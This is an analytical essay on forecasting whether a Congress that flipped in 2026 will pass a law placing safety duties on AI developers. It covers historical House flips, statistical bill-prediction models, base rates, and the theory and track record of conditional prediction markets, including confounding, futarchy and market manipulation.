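The House changed hands in 2006, 2010, 2018 and 2022, and each change produced divided government. Only 2006 closely resembles 2026, because Democrats won both chambers while a Republican stayed in the White House. They had campaigned on six bills, and the House passed all six in January 2007.

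| Promise in 2006 | Outcome by the end of 2008 |
|---|---|
| Raise the minimum wage to $7.25 | Law in May 2007, inside a bill that funded the Iraq war |
| Carry out the 9/11 Commission's recommendations | Law in August 2007 |
| Cut interest rates on student loans | Law in September 2007, through reconciliation |
| End oil subsidies and fund clean energy | Law in December 2007, without the repeal of the oil tax breaks |
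| Let Medicare negotiate drug prices | Blocked in the Senate, 55 votes to 42 |
| Fund more embryonic stem-cell research | Vetoed by President Bush |

Four of the six became law at least in part. In each case, Bush either was willing to sign the measure or needed the bill that contained it. Iraq was the issue that had done most to win Democrats the election, but their timetable for leaving failed because Bush vetoed it.

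After the 2010 elections, Republicans held only the House. Their *Pledge to America* promised to repeal the health reform, cut $100 billion from spending in the first year, and make all the Bush tax cuts permanent. The House passed the repeal in January 2011, and the Senate rejected it two weeks later, but Congress repealed one unpopular tax-reporting rule in the health law with support from both parties. The first year's spending cut was about $38 billion. In the last days of that Congress, the two parties made the tax cuts permanent except for the highest incomes. By Curry and Lee's count, neither party got most of what it wanted on any priority in those two years.

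The Democratic House elected in 2018 reserved the number H.R. 1 for a bill on voting and ethics, H.R. 3 for one on drug prices, and H.R. 8 for one on background checks for gun buyers. It passed all three in 2019, along with a $15 minimum wage, but the Republican Senate voted on none of them. The laws that did pass had support from both parties. For example, a ban on most surprise medical bills, which both parties had worked on in committee, became law in December 2020 as part of a year-end spending package.

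Republicans took the House again in 2022 and passed their energy, border security and parental rights bills in the spring of 2023. None became law, but the deal to raise the debt ceiling included some of the energy bill's changes to environmental reviews, along with limits on spending. Biden signed the debt ceiling bill five days after it was introduced, according to the Congressional Record. He vetoed nine resolutions that year that would have overturned agency rules or a District of Columbia law, and Congress overrode none of the vetoes.

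Republican infighting may also have contributed to the low output of those two years. *2023 congressional recap* (Howerter, 2024) records that Republicans needed 15 ballots to elect a speaker and removed him within the year. Axios' *The 118th Congress passed the fewest bills in decades* (2024) suggested that unified Republican control in 2025 would show whether divided government or party infighting was to blame. The first year of unified control produced 61 laws, up from 34 in 2023. However, some of the 61 were resolutions cancelling Biden-era rules, and such resolutions need only a simple majority and a president willing to sign them.

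In each case, the flip let the new House majority schedule votes, and it did so within weeks or months. Whether a bill became law depended on the president and on the Senate, where either the 60-vote threshold or the majority party could block it. An AI bill could therefore pass the House in early 2027 and still have little chance of becoming law.

A bill that passes the House but stalls can still lead to a law in a later Congress. Medicare negotiation failed in 2007, passed the House in a new form in 2019, and became law in 2022, when Democrats held both chambers and the presidency. The Laken Riley Act, which requires the detention of undocumented immigrants arrested for theft and similar crimes, passed the House in March 2024. The Senate didn't take it up until Republicans controlled the chamber, and it then became the first law of the 119th Congress, as the U.S. Senate's *Commonly Searched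 for Legislation (119th Congress)* (2026) shows. A two-year forecast would have correctly scored the first attempts as failures.

### Statistical models of single bills

A base rate gives every bill in a group the same chance. To tell the bills apart, researchers train statistical models on earlier bills. *Textual Predictors of Bill Survival in Congressional Committees* (Yano, Smith and Wilkerson, 2012) predicts whether House bills would get out of committee. Only about one in eight did. The first model used facts about the sponsor and the committee, such as whether the sponsor belonged to the majority party. Adding the words of the bill reduced the errors significantly.

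*Predicting and understanding law-making with word vectors and an ensemble model* (Nay, 2017) forecast whether bills would become law. Nay trained the model on earlier Congresses, predicted every bill in the next one, and repeated this up to 2013–14. On the day a bill was introduced, facts such as the sponsor's party predicted its fate better than its text did. With the latest version of each bill, the text predicted better than those facts. Combining the two always worked best. Predictions from later versions are better partly because a bill that has been amended and passed by one chamber is one of the few to get that far.

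GovTrack, a website that tracks legislation, has published similar scores. It first calculated them with its own formula, based on factors such as the sponsor's position and the number of cosponsors, and later displayed figures from Skopos Labs, which Nay co-founded.

The accuracy of such models can be misleading because few bills become law. Of the nearly 70,000 bills in the period Nay studied, 2,513 (3.6%) became law, so predicting that every bill would fail would have been right more than 96% of the time. In 2023–24, the same prediction would have been right 98.3% of the time.

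A useful model can be less accurate than a prediction that every bill fails. Suppose a model had picked out 500 bills in 2023–24 as likely laws, and 200 of them had passed. It would have made 374 errors (300 false alarms and 74 missed laws), for an accuracy of 97.7%. But 40% of the bills it picked would have become law, against 1.7% of all bills, so a lobbyist with limited time would much prefer its list. Calibration and discrimination are therefore better tests of a model than accuracy.

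Even a model that does well on both tests may be poor on AI bills. Much of its skill can come from recognising bills that name clinics or authorise commemorative coins. It also learns that bills from the majority party do better. When Trahan and Schiff join the majority in January, the model would probably raise their bills' scores even if the text stayed the same. That increase would be based on the average for past sponsors, many of whom had a president of their own party or an unopposed bill.

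*Political Actor Agent* (Li, Gong and Jiang, 2024) used large language models to play House members and predicted recorded votes from 2021 to 2024 more accurately than earlier methods. But the models' training data may have included the results of those votes, and predicting recorded votes doesn't help with the many bills that never get one. A forecaster could use this method to estimate how many Republican senators would support a particular draft, if she tested it on votes held after the model's training ended.

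### A base rate for a new duty on AI developers

The forecast is whether the Congress that sits from 2027 to January 2029 will enact a statute that puts a binding safety duty, such as testing, audits or incident reports, on developers of advanced AI. Executive orders don't count, and neither do rules only for deepfakes or for chatbots that children use. No law of exactly this kind exists, so the forecaster has to use the record of something similar.

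| Comparison group | Record | Implied chance |
|---|---|---|
| All single bills, 2023–24 | 274 of 16,554 became law | 2%, or about 5% counting bills folded into others |
| A general consumer privacy law, 2001–2024 | Enacted in none of 12 Congresses | about 7% |
| Salient issues, 2011–12 | Congress acted on 29% | 29% |
| Majority priorities under divided control, 1985–2020 | 49% led to a new law | 49% |

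Privacy legislation may be the closest parallel in substance. The Federal Trade Commission asked Congress for an online privacy law in 2000. In 2022 a bipartisan bill cleared its House committee by 53 votes to 2 but never reached the floor, largely because of a dispute over whether it should preempt California's law. Twelve failures don't make the chance of passage zero. A common correction, the rule of succession, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, which gives a chance of 1 in 14, or about 7%.

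The first two rows are probably too low, because a single bill is only one of several routes to the same policy and AI now gets far more attention than the typical bill. The last two are too high. Congress could act on "AI" by passing a law on chatbots without putting duties on developers. Nobody yet knows whether Democratic leaders will make developer duties a priority, and majorities name only about 16 priorities per Congress.

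That uncertainty can go into the estimate directly. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that leaders make developer duties a priority. On Curry and Lee's record for divided control, they would then get most of what they want 15% of the time and a compromise 34% of the time. If half of the compromises keep a binding duty, the chance of a law with one is 15% + 17%, or 32%. If leaders don't make it a priority, about 3% is reasonable, between the two figures for ordinary bills. Together:

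$$0.25 \times 32\% + 0.75 \times 3\% \approx 10\%$$

The one-in-four and one-half figures are judgements, and the result depends heavily on the first. Changing it to one in ten gives about 6%, and changing it to one in two gives about 18%. For comparison, Metaculus forecasters in 2025 gave a 35% chance to mandatory safety checks before January 2029, but that forecast also covered executive orders and regulations.

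The same method gives a rough estimate of what the flip changed. If Republicans had kept Congress, Curry and Lee's figures for unified control imply that their priorities would have succeeded 46% of the time, instead of 32% under divided government. But Republican leaders would have been less likely to make developer duties a priority. If there was a one in twenty chance that they would, the total chance comes to about 5%, half the figure for a Democratic Congress. The flip helps by putting the subject on the agenda, though divided government offsets some of the gain.

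Part of the uncertainty will disappear in January, when leaders give their opening speeches and assign the reserved bill numbers, usually H.R. 1 to H.R. 10 in the House and S. 1 to S. 5 in the Senate. If a bill with developer duties gets one of these numbers, the estimate should rise from 10% to about 30%. If leaders in both chambers pass over the subject, the estimate should fall to about 3% until an incident or a deal on a must-pass bill gives reason to revise it.

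## What a conditional price means in theory

The base-rate estimates for a law on AI developers, 10% under a Democratic Congress and 5% under a Republican one, rest on judgements about leaders' priorities. Market prices could also provide these two probabilities. But the price for the less likely Congress is usually unreliable, and even two accurate prices would not show how much a change in party control affects the law's chance of passing.

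### Dividing the price of a joint contract

Suppose that before an election an exchange lists a contract on the flip and two joint contracts:

| Contract | Price in cents |
|---|---|
| The chamber flips | 85 |
| The chamber flips and the bill becomes law | 10 |
| The chamber doesn't flip and the bill becomes law | 2 |

If a flip costs 85 cents, "no flip" is worth 15. Dividing each joint price by the price of its branch gives the two conditional probabilities:

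$$P(\text{bill} \mid \text{flip}) = \frac{10}{85} = 11.8\% \qquad P(\text{bill} \mid \text{no flip}) = \frac{2}{15} = 13.3\%$$

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, proposed using conditional markets to guide decisions. His 2002 slides, *Conditional Markets*, show how an exchange can create such contracts. They split one dollar into four pieces, one for each combination of war or no war and moving troops or not. The exchange can sell a full set for $1 without risk, because exactly one piece will pay out the dollar. In the example here, the four pieces cost 10 cents (flip and bill), 75 cents (flip, no bill), 2 cents (no flip, bill) and 13 cents (neither).

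Dividing the joint contract's price by the flip contract's price works best if both contracts pay at about the same time, and these don't. The exchange can settle the flip contract within weeks of the vote, but the joint contract may stay open for two more years. Suppose the joint contract has a true 10% chance of paying out and traders want 5% a year on locked-up money. Buyers will pay at most 9 cents, and nobody will bet against the contract until its price passes 18 cents. Any price in between can persist, so the calculated P(bill | flip) could be anywhere from 11% to 22%.

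### Trading a called-off contract

The other way to get the number is a called-off contract, whose price needs no division. A buyer pays *x* cents for a contract on the bill. If the chamber doesn't flip, the exchange returns her *x* cents. If it does flip, she gets $1 if the bill becomes law and nothing if it fails. Her average gain, in dollars, is

$$P(\text{flip}) \times \big[P(\text{bill} \mid \text{flip}) - x\big]$$

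She breaks even only if *x* equals P(bill | flip), so the fair price in the example is 11.8 cents.

She could build the same bet out of the other contracts. She buys one "flip and bill" contract for 10 cents and pays for it by selling 0.118 of a "flip" contract. If the chamber doesn't flip, both contracts are worthless and she gains and loses nothing. If it does flip, she owes 11.8 cents whether or not the bill passes, and collects $1 if it passes. Because traders can switch between the two forms of the bet, the prices of the two forms should agree wherever there is enough money to make switching worthwhile.

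Refunds make called-off contracts harder for an exchange to run. Suppose a trader buys at 10 cents, sells at 20 and withdraws her profit, and then the chamber doesn't flip. To undo every trade, the exchange would have to recover her 10-cent profit, so it must either hold everyone's winnings until the election or bear the loss.

### What one cent of error does

Dividing a joint price by the price of its branch magnifies any error in the joint price. A one-cent error becomes 1 / 0.85, or 1.2 percentage points, in the forecast conditional on the flip, and 1 / 0.15, or 6.7 points, in the forecast conditional on no flip.

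| Branch | One cent too high | As priced | One cent too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip | 10.6% | 11.8% | 12.9% |
| No flip | 6.7% | 13.3% | 20% |

Taken at face value, the prices imply that a flip makes the bill slightly less likely. With one-cent errors, the flip could appear to raise the bill's chance by 6 points or lower it by 9. An error in the price of the flip also changes P(bill | no flip) more than P(bill | flip), because no flip is the less likely outcome. If the flip's true chance were 90%, P(bill | flip) would fall only to 11.1%, but P(bill | no flip) would rise to 20%.

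One cent is a small error for a market on AI legislation. Polymarket's 2026 contract fell 7 cents on a day when people traded about $150. The probabilities of the two branches can also be further apart than in the example. Kalshi's last price for a Democratic House in 2026 was 94 cents, which left 6 cents for the Republican branch. A one-cent error in a joint contract on that branch would have changed the conditional probability by 17 points.

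For very cheap contracts, these errors tend to make the price too high. The economists Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz gave one reason in a chapter of Hahn and Tetlock's *Information Markets* (2006). Suppose an event has a 3% chance, and a dealer with costs of 1 cent buys contracts at 2 cents and sells them at 4. Traders also have costs of 1 cent, so they buy only if they think the chance is above 5% and sell only if they think it is below 1%. A buyer has to overestimate the chance by two-thirds, while a seller has to underestimate it by a factor of three. The smaller mistake is probably more common, so there are more buyers than sellers and the price rises.

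If the "no flip and bill" contract costs 2 cents but is worth 1, few traders would lock up 98 cents for two years to gain the difference. Yet the extra cent raises the implied P(bill | no flip) from 6.7% to 13.3%.

Called-off contracts have the same weakness in another form. If a trader thinks the true P(bill | no flip) is 20% and the price is 13.3 cents, she expects to gain 6.7 cents when the chamber doesn't flip. That happens 15% of the time, so the trade is worth 1 cent on average. The same 6.7-cent error in the flip branch would be worth 5.7 cents, so traders with limited time and money will study the likely branch and ignore the other.

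*Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, a 2025 post from the prediction site's newsletter, makes this point with an example in which the expected return is too high to support it. A trader believes that a contract priced at 50% should be at 80%, in a market with an even chance of being called off. The post concludes that the trade is not worth making if savings accounts pay 4%. But she would expect to gain 15 cents on each 50-cent contract, or 30%, which is more than savings at 4% a year would earn in six years. The argument does hold for smaller pricing errors and less likely conditions, such as the one in the example here.

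### Why the conditional probability is not the effect

Even if every price is exactly right, the gap between P(bill | flip) and P(bill | no flip) doesn't measure the flip's effect on the bill's chances, because something else may affect both the election and the bill.

Take an invented case. There is a 50% chance that the public becomes alarmed about AI before the election. Alarm raises the chance of a flip from 50% to 90%, and it raises the chance of a bill from 5% to 30%, because members of both parties want to respond to it. The flip itself does nothing for the bill. In 2,000 possible futures, the averages look like this:

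| | Flips | Bills after a flip | No flips | Bills without a flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm (1,000 futures) | 900 | 270 | 100 | 30 |
| No alarm (1,000 futures) | 500 | 25 | 500 | 25 |
| All 2,000 | 1,400 | 295 | 600 | 55 |

In the first two rows, the bill passes 30% of the time with alarm and 5% without, whether or not there is a flip. Yet in the bottom row, P(bill | flip) is 295 / 1,400, or 21%, and P(bill | no flip) is 55 / 600, or 9%. The 12-point gap comes entirely from the alarm, which was present in 64% of the futures with a flip and only 17% of those without one. This is confounding, in which a common cause makes two events correlated even though neither causes the other.

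Statisticians write the other quantity as P(bill | do(flip)), the chance of the bill if someone could make the chamber flip and change nothing else. The difference lies in how often each formula counts the alarm:

$$P(\text{bill} \mid \text{flip}) = \sum_a P(a \mid \text{flip})\,P(\text{bill} \mid \text{flip}, a)$$

$$P(\text{bill} \mid do(\text{flip})) = \sum_a P(a)\,P(\text{bill} \mid \text{flip}, a)$$

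Here *a* stands for alarm or no alarm. In the second formula alarm has its ordinary chance of 50%, because forcing a flip would not make anyone more worried about AI. The result is 17.5% with or without a flip, so the flip has no effect.

More trading wouldn't fix this. A trader who understood the whole set-up and knew that the flip has no effect would still pay up to 21 cents for the contract that is called off if there is no flip, because the bill passes in 21% of the cases where the flip happens.

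Confounding can also hide a real effect. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a recession, and a recession raises the chance of a flip from 50% to 90% because voters blame the president's party. In normal times the bill has a 20% chance of passing with a flip and 10% without. In a recession these chances fall to 6% and 3% because Congress has other priorities. The flip doubles the bill's chances either way and adds 6.5 points on average. But the conditional probability of passage is 11% given a flip and 8.8% given no flip, a gap of about 2 points. The gap is smaller than the effect because most flips happen in recessions, when the bill is less likely to pass.

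The gap in the alarm case also depends on the date of the prices. If everyone already knows that the public is alarmed, P(bill | flip) and P(bill | no flip) are both 30%. If traders are 90% sure of it, the figures are 28.5% and 21%, so a gap of about 7 points remains. The problem is therefore smaller for prices from the eve of an election than for prices from the summer before. Some of it remains even then, because the vote may reveal public alarm that the polls missed.

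### Candidates, share prices and wars

Wolfers and Zitzewitz illustrated the problem using real prices from the 2004 race for the Democratic presidential nomination. The Iowa Electronic Markets, a small exchange run by academics, sold contracts that paid one cent for each percentage point of the vote the Democrats won in November, but only if a named candidate was the nominee. On 29 January, John Edwards's contract cost 8.2 cents and his chance of nomination was 14.8%, so his expected share of the vote as nominee was 8.2 / 14.8, or 55.4%. John Kerry's was 50.1%, so a party choosing by these prices would have nominated Edwards.

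But Edwards was far behind at the time. To win the nomination, he would have needed an unusually good campaign or a shift in public opinion in his favor, and either would also have helped him in November. The 55.4% therefore applies to cases where Edwards comes back to win the nomination, and it is too high as a forecast of how he would do if the party simply picked him.

A second example in the chapter shows how large the error can be. During 2004, bad economic news was hurting both US share prices and the price of George W. Bush's re-election contract, so the two tended to move together. A naive reading of this pattern was that his victory would raise share prices by about 20%. Election night gave a cleaner test because the news was about votes, not the economy. Leaked exit polls cut Bush's chances from 55% to 30%, and shares fell by 1%. When the real counts reversed the polls, his chances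 rose to more than 90% and shares rose by about 1.5%. These moves imply that a Bush victory would raise share prices by between 2.5% and 4%, a fifth or less of the naive figure.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz propose building such tests into the contracts. The idea is to find an event that changes the condition and has no other connection to the outcome. For a flip, it might be a court ruling that redraws congressional districts. Traders would price the bill and the flip, both with the ruling and without it, and the effect would be

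$$\text{effect of the flip} = \frac{\text{change in the bill's chance}}{\text{change in the flip's chance}}$$

Suppose the flip would raise the bill's chance of passing by 10 points, and the ruling raises the chance of a flip by 10 points. The ruling should then move the bill's price by one cent, which is too little to detect in a market where a few dollars can move the price further. Wolfers and Zitzewitz acknowledge several of these obstacles, including small probabilities and traders who may have no interest in such contracts.

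Nearly a decade later, Anders_H (2015) described the problem in general form in the LessWrong post *Prediction Markets are Confounded*. In the example, there are seven equally likely futures after a presidential election between Hillary Clinton and Jeb Bush. Clinton wins in three and Bush in four. North Korea attacks the United States with a nuclear weapon in one of Clinton's futures and one of Bush's, and would have done so whoever had won. The market therefore gives a one in three chance of an attack under Clinton and one in four under Bush. Voters who followed the market would choose Bush to reduce the risk of an attack, although electing him wouldn't reduce it. The probabilities differ because whether Kim Jong-un stays in power affects both the election and the attack.

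Anders_H considers running separate markets for each state of the common cause. In the alarm case, this would remove the 12-point gap, because traders would give the bill 30% if the public is alarmed and 5% if it isn't, with or without a flip. But someone has to know the common causes in advance and write settlement rules for things like "public alarm". Three such causes, each either present or absent, make eight combinations, and an exchange would need a price with a flip and a price without one for each, or 16 conditional prices in all. It would refund nearly all the trades, so few people would make them.

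The blogger Dynomight brought the argument to a wider audience. *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022) compares conditional markets to observational studies in medicine, which can show that two things go together without showing why. In one example, prices in a play-money market on the war in Ukraine implied an 18% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat that year if NATO declared a no-fly zone, and 5.4% if it didn't. The gap could arise because a no-fly zone would lead to clashes and escalation, but the same gap could arise because a declaration would reveal that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people thought and might take other dangerous steps.

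Dynomight points out that setting the condition earlier than the outcome rules out reverse causation but not a common cause. For example, a law signed in 2028 can't have caused the results of the 2026 congressional elections, but alarm about AI in 2026 could have influenced both.

Dynomight also describes Hanson's proposed remedy for elections, which is to call off every bet unless the vote is nearly tied. In a near-tie, chance decides the winner, so the public is about equally alarmed whichever party wins, and the difference between the prices comes close to the effect. But close elections are rare. Democrats won both chambers by clear margins in 2026, so the exchange would have refunded every bet. The method also measures the effect of a narrow majority, which may do less for a bill than a large one.

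### Prices that decide what happens

Hanson's broader proposal, futarchy, is to let conditional markets choose policies. This seems to solve confounding, because no outside cause can determine the choice if the price alone does. Dynomight argues that the market's own later price then becomes the source of bias.

In the argument's example, coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails, and nobody knows which. Traders buy contracts that pay $1 for heads. The coin with the higher price when trading ends gets flipped, and everyone who bet on the other coin gets a refund. Coin A is more likely to land heads, but B's contracts are worth more because their buyers are unlikely to lose money. If someone finds out before trading ends that B always lands tails, its price collapses and its buyers get a refund. If B always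 lands heads, they collect $1.

Bolton Bailey, a Manifold user, ran this market in 2025 and promised to reveal the truth about coin B a day before trading closed. Traders pushed coin B to about 90%, according to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*.

Hanson answered in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that he had discussed this bias since 1999 and that it needs a particular order of events: traders set a price, then new information arrives, then someone decides. When Bailey's market closed, traders knew what coin B was and the prices were right. Dynomight's reply was a version with no known end. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that trading stops and an equal chance that someone reveals coin B's nature. Coin B's fair price before any revelation is then

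$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.59 + 0.5 \times 0.59}{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.59} \approx 74\%$$

Coin B's price is the chance that it gets flipped and lands heads, before or after the revelation, divided by the chance that it gets flipped at all. Half the time trading stops before the revelation, and the market picks coin B, the worse coin, because its price is 74 cents and the other coin's is 60.

Hanson agrees that such prices mislead and that nobody should base decisions on them. He proposes avoiding the sequence. If the date of the decision is uncertain, the organiser can run a new market just before each possible date, with coin A, coin B, and waiting as the options.

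The same bias arises if the person who decides knows more than the traders. Hanson's *Decision Selection Bias* uses the example of a company's board deciding whether to dismiss its chief executive. With round numbers, suppose there are two equally likely situations, and only the board knows which one holds:

| Situation | Share price if the board keeps her | Share price if it dismisses her | Board's choice |
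|---|---|---|---|
| One | $130 | $120 | Keep |
| Two | $80 | $100 | Dismiss |

Traders know that the board will keep her only in situation one, so the price is $130 conditional on keeping her and $100 conditional on dismissing her, which makes her look worth keeping. But for someone without the board's knowledge, the average value is $105 if she stays and $110 if she goes. Hanson deliberately chose an extreme case, and he finds that most patterns of share values don't produce a wrong recommendation. As remedies, he suggests letting board members trade, so that prices include what they know, and announcing the time of the decision shortly beforehand.

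Neither remedy carries over well to an election. More than a hundred million voters decide the result, and many of them don't know in the summer how they will vote in the autumn. It helps that the date is public, but information keeps arriving until the last day. Hanson may be right that a company can design its decision process to avoid the bias, but Dynomight's warning applies almost fully to P(bill | flip).

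### Why honest traders may lose out

When a decision depends on the price, traders can also profit by distorting the price. Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, give the example of a manager who will hire whichever of two people a conditional market rates more likely to finish a project on time. The market gives A a 60% chance and B an 80% chance. An expert agrees about B but believes A's chance is 70%.

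The market pays a trader for improving its forecasts, but only the forecast for the person the manager hires can earn her anything. If she is honest, she raises candidate A to 70%, the manager hires candidate B, and she earns nothing. If she also pushes B down to 69%, the manager hires A, the worse candidate, and she is paid for her correction to A. She loses no money on the false trade, because trades on B are cancelled if B isn't hired.

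An advocacy coalition could create the same problem by announcing that it will campaign for whichever of two AI bills has the higher price. A price threshold also distorts trading, as Dynomight's 2022 post shows. Suppose the coalition will back a bill only if its called-off contract costs more than 25 cents. The price is 30 cents, and a trader thinks it should be 20. If she bets against the bill and other traders come to agree with her, the price drops below 25, the coalition doesn't back the bill, and she gets only a refund. Her bet stands only if the others keep disagreeing with her, and then she is more likely to be wrong. Sceptics therefore have little reason to trade, and the price stays too high.

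How often people would exploit this is less clear. Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel (2017), in *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets*, recruited online workers to trade on two urns, each with either 32 or 68 black balls out of 100. The traders knew the numbers. A decision-maker who didn't know them used the prices to choose an urn, then drew one ball. Some people distorted prices when they traded alone and the urn with the higher price was chosen. The manipulation disappeared when a second trader took part.

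In the hiring example, a second trader can make it unprofitable for the expert to distort B's price. If the market pays by the Brier score, her honest correction on A earns her 0.1², or 0.01, on average if the manager hires A. If another trader restores B's price and the manager hires B, her false trade on B stands and loses her 0.11², or 0.0121. She profits on average only if the distortion has a better than 55% chance of lasting until the close.

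That is somewhat reassuring for large markets but less so for contracts on bills, where a single trader may well make the last trade. The participants in the experiment earned about $2.50 each and had no stake in which urn the decision-maker chose. A company facing new AI rules does have a stake in the outcome, and might be willing to lose a few thousand dollars to change a coalition's plans.

### What randomising repairs

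Dynomight also offered a proof that no payment rule can make traders reveal their true beliefs if the market cancels all bets whenever the final price is below a threshold. Suppose two traders agree that the price has a 50% chance of ending above the threshold, and that the bill would then have a 60% chance of passing. If the price ends below the threshold, one trader thinks the bill would have a 40% chance if the coalition backed it anyway, and the other thinks 10%. Overall, they give the bill a 50% and a 35% chance. But the market refunds both traders if the price ends below the threshold, so they have the same incentives and will pay the same price.

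The proof is sound under its assumption that bets below the threshold never count. Chen and colleagues had reached a closely related result in 2011, which also shows how to avoid the problem. They proved that a payment rule can reward honest forecasts exactly when every option has some chance of being chosen. If an option has no chance, a trader's forecast about it can never affect her pay.

The coalition can remove traders' incentive to influence its choice by choosing partly at random and paying more for forecasts about unlikely choices. Suppose it backs the higher-priced bill 95% of the time and the other bill 5% of the time. It divides each payment by the probability of the choice, so forecasts on the unlikely bill pay 20 times their original amount. Since 0.05 × 20 = 1, a trader's average reward no longer depends on which bill the coalition favors. This guarantee holds only if the trader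 doesn't trade again, because someone who trades several times may still bluff early and profit later.

Wang and Pfeiffer (2021) showed in *Securities Based Decision Markets* that exchanges can do this with ordinary contracts. A contract on the unlikely bill would pay $20 if the coalition chose that bill and it became law, and nothing otherwise, with no refunds. If the coalition had a 5% chance of choosing the bill, and the bill had a 60% chance of becoming law with its support, the contract would be worth 0.05 × 0.6 × $20, or 60 cents, so a trader could read the price as a 60% probability.

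Randomising means that one time in 20, the coalition would work for the bill it believes is worse. Reducing that chance makes the payments larger. At 1% the contract has to pay $100, and the sponsor's possible loss grows without limit as the chance approaches zero. In the urn experiment, a partly random rule also led to more wrong choices than following the higher price.

Hanson's version in *Decision Selection Bias* is less risky, because it randomly rejects about 5% of the changes that an organisation would otherwise adopt, and not making a change is usually safer than making a bad one. This gives good estimates for leaving things alone, but the price conditional on adopting a change can still be biased.

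*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) proposes avoiding random choices by paying forecasters to predict a related signal that the decision-maker can always observe. A coalition might use its private count of senators who favour each bill. Since it would have that count whichever bill it chose, it could pay every forecaster and always back the bill with the better forecast. The forecasts are only as good as the count, and the forecasters must not be able to influence it.

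These designs assume that traders care only about their winnings. *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* (Monroe and Waggoner, 2024) combines a forecasting stage with a vote among people who also care about the result. Forecasters are paid in the way Chen and colleagues suggest. The outcome approaches the best one if no participant's stake is large compared with the total, but a few companies have very large stakes in AI legislation.

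Randomisation can't make P(bill | flip) measure the effect of a flip, because nobody can randomise an election. It can help with choices that a group controls, such as which bill to support.

### Planning for a Congress or helping to elect one

A group that has to plan for whichever Congress is elected needs the conditional probability. In the alarm case, it should budget and staff for a 21% chance of a bill if the chamber flips and a 9% chance if it doesn't. The group doesn't need to know why bills are more common after a flip, because it isn't trying to cause a flip. It can use the flip as evidence that the public is alarmed. If it learns directly whether the public is alarmed, it should replace the 21% with 30% if the public is alarmed or 5% if it isn't.

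A donor deciding whether to spend money on the election needs to know the effect of a flip on the bill's chance of passing. Suppose her money would raise the chance of a flip by 2 points. If she multiplies that by the 12-point gap, she will think her money adds about a quarter of a point to the bill's chance, when it adds nothing. In the recession case she would underestimate the effect of her money. Using the 2-point gap, she would calculate that it adds 0.04 points, when it adds 0.13.

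Some decisions require both conditional probabilities and causal effects. Consider a group that must accept or refuse a weak compromise before the election. It can't affect the flip, so it can use conditional probabilities for that part of the calculation. But refusing is the group's own act, so it also needs to know how refusing would change the chance of a stronger bill later. A market conditional on "the compromise fails" would not measure that effect, because compromises often fail when opposition is strong, and strong opposition also makes a later bill less likely. The price would therefore probably understate the chance of a stronger bill after a refusal that the group chose for its own reasons.

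## How conditional forecasts have done when tested

A conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition happens, so most of the forecasts in this section were never scored. None of the tests covers a change in party control followed by a bill. The closest ones concern presidential nominees, a war, and share prices on election nights.

### Contracts on nominees

The Iowa Electronic Markets, the academic exchange that also ran the 2004 nominee contracts, held an early large test in 1996 (Berg and Rietz, 2003, *Prediction Markets as Decision Support Systems*). In February it listed a pair of contracts for each leading Republican who might face Bill Clinton. Bob Dole's pair paid out like the 2004 contracts, one on the Republican share of the two-party vote and the other on the Democratic share. The two shares add up to 100, so the pair's combined price in cents gave Dole's percentage chance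 of nomination. If the Republican contract cost 43 cents and the Democratic one 47, the prices implied a 90% chance of nomination and an expected vote share, if nominated, of 43 / 90, or 47.8%.

Traders exchanged nearly 9,000 contracts in the 39 days to 13 March, when Dole's last serious rival, Steve Forbes, withdrew. On average, the prices implied that Clinton would beat Dole by 5.2 points. He won by 9.2, so the forecast, made eight months ahead, was off by 2 points on each man's share. On the eve of presidential elections, the exchange's vote-share prices are off by about 1.3 points on average, according to Berg and Rietz's chapter in Hahn and Tetlock's book.

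That is a good forecast but a weak test of conditional pricing, because Dole's chance of nomination was above 90% from 6 March, and a forecast conditional on something nearly certain is almost an ordinary forecast. The prices for his rivals were the ones that could have changed a decision. On average, they put the other Republicans slightly ahead of Clinton, and Berg and Rietz concluded that the party could have picked a stronger nominee. About 80% of the contracts traded were in the rivals' pairs. All of them became worthless when Dole won the nomination, and it remains unknown whether Forbes would have beaten Clinton.

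The forecasts for Dole's rivals were also erratic, with a standard deviation of 6.6 points against 3.2 for his, partly because their contracts were so cheap. If both contracts in Forbes's pair cost 2 cents, the forecast put him level with Clinton, and a rise of a fifth of a cent in one of them would shift the forecast margin by nearly 5 points.

In 2008 people derived conditional forecasts from two ordinary contracts, one on a candidate winning the nomination and one on the same candidate winning the presidency. A candidate can hardly become president without the nomination, so dividing the presidency price by the nomination price gives the chance of winning if nominated. The blog post *Prediction Markets This Morning* (2008) recorded the prices on the exchange Intrade on 11 February. Hillary Clinton's contracts cost 29.9 cents for the nomination and 21.5 cents for the presidency, which implies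 a 72% chance of winning if nominated. A one-cent error in the presidency price would have moved that figure by more than 3 percentage points.

On the same day, Peter McCluskey "did a little trading" to push these ratios towards Barack Obama. He explained in *Electability of Clinton, Obama* (2008) that the prices implied the two Democrats were about equally electable, although most other evidence suggested that Obama had more support among independents and Republicans. His trades may well have improved the ratios, but an outsider reading them that evening couldn't have told his opinion from other traders'.

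Traders don't reliably correct such errors, even in heavily traded markets. *The Extent of Price Misalignment* reports that, for months before a US presidential election, people could buy a contract on one exchange and sell the same contract on another for a profit of 1 to 5% after costs. The gaps also appeared in the busy markets on party nominations. Anyone who calculates a conditional probability from the nomination price on one exchange and the election price on another carries that gap into the result.

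Malhotra and Snowberg's *The 2008 Presidential Primaries through the Lens of Prediction Markets* (2008) tracked the ratio through the primaries to test whether a long contest hurts a party's nominee, and found that it made little difference. Eggers objected in *Studying the 2008 primaries with prediction markets* (2009) that most primaries didn't change how long anyone expected the contest to last, so there was little to detect. The March votes in Ohio and Texas did prolong it, and Obama's implied chance fell by 3 points. But those votes also showed that he was weak in Ohio, a state he would need in November, so the test couldn't have separated the effect of a longer contest from that of ordinary campaign news.

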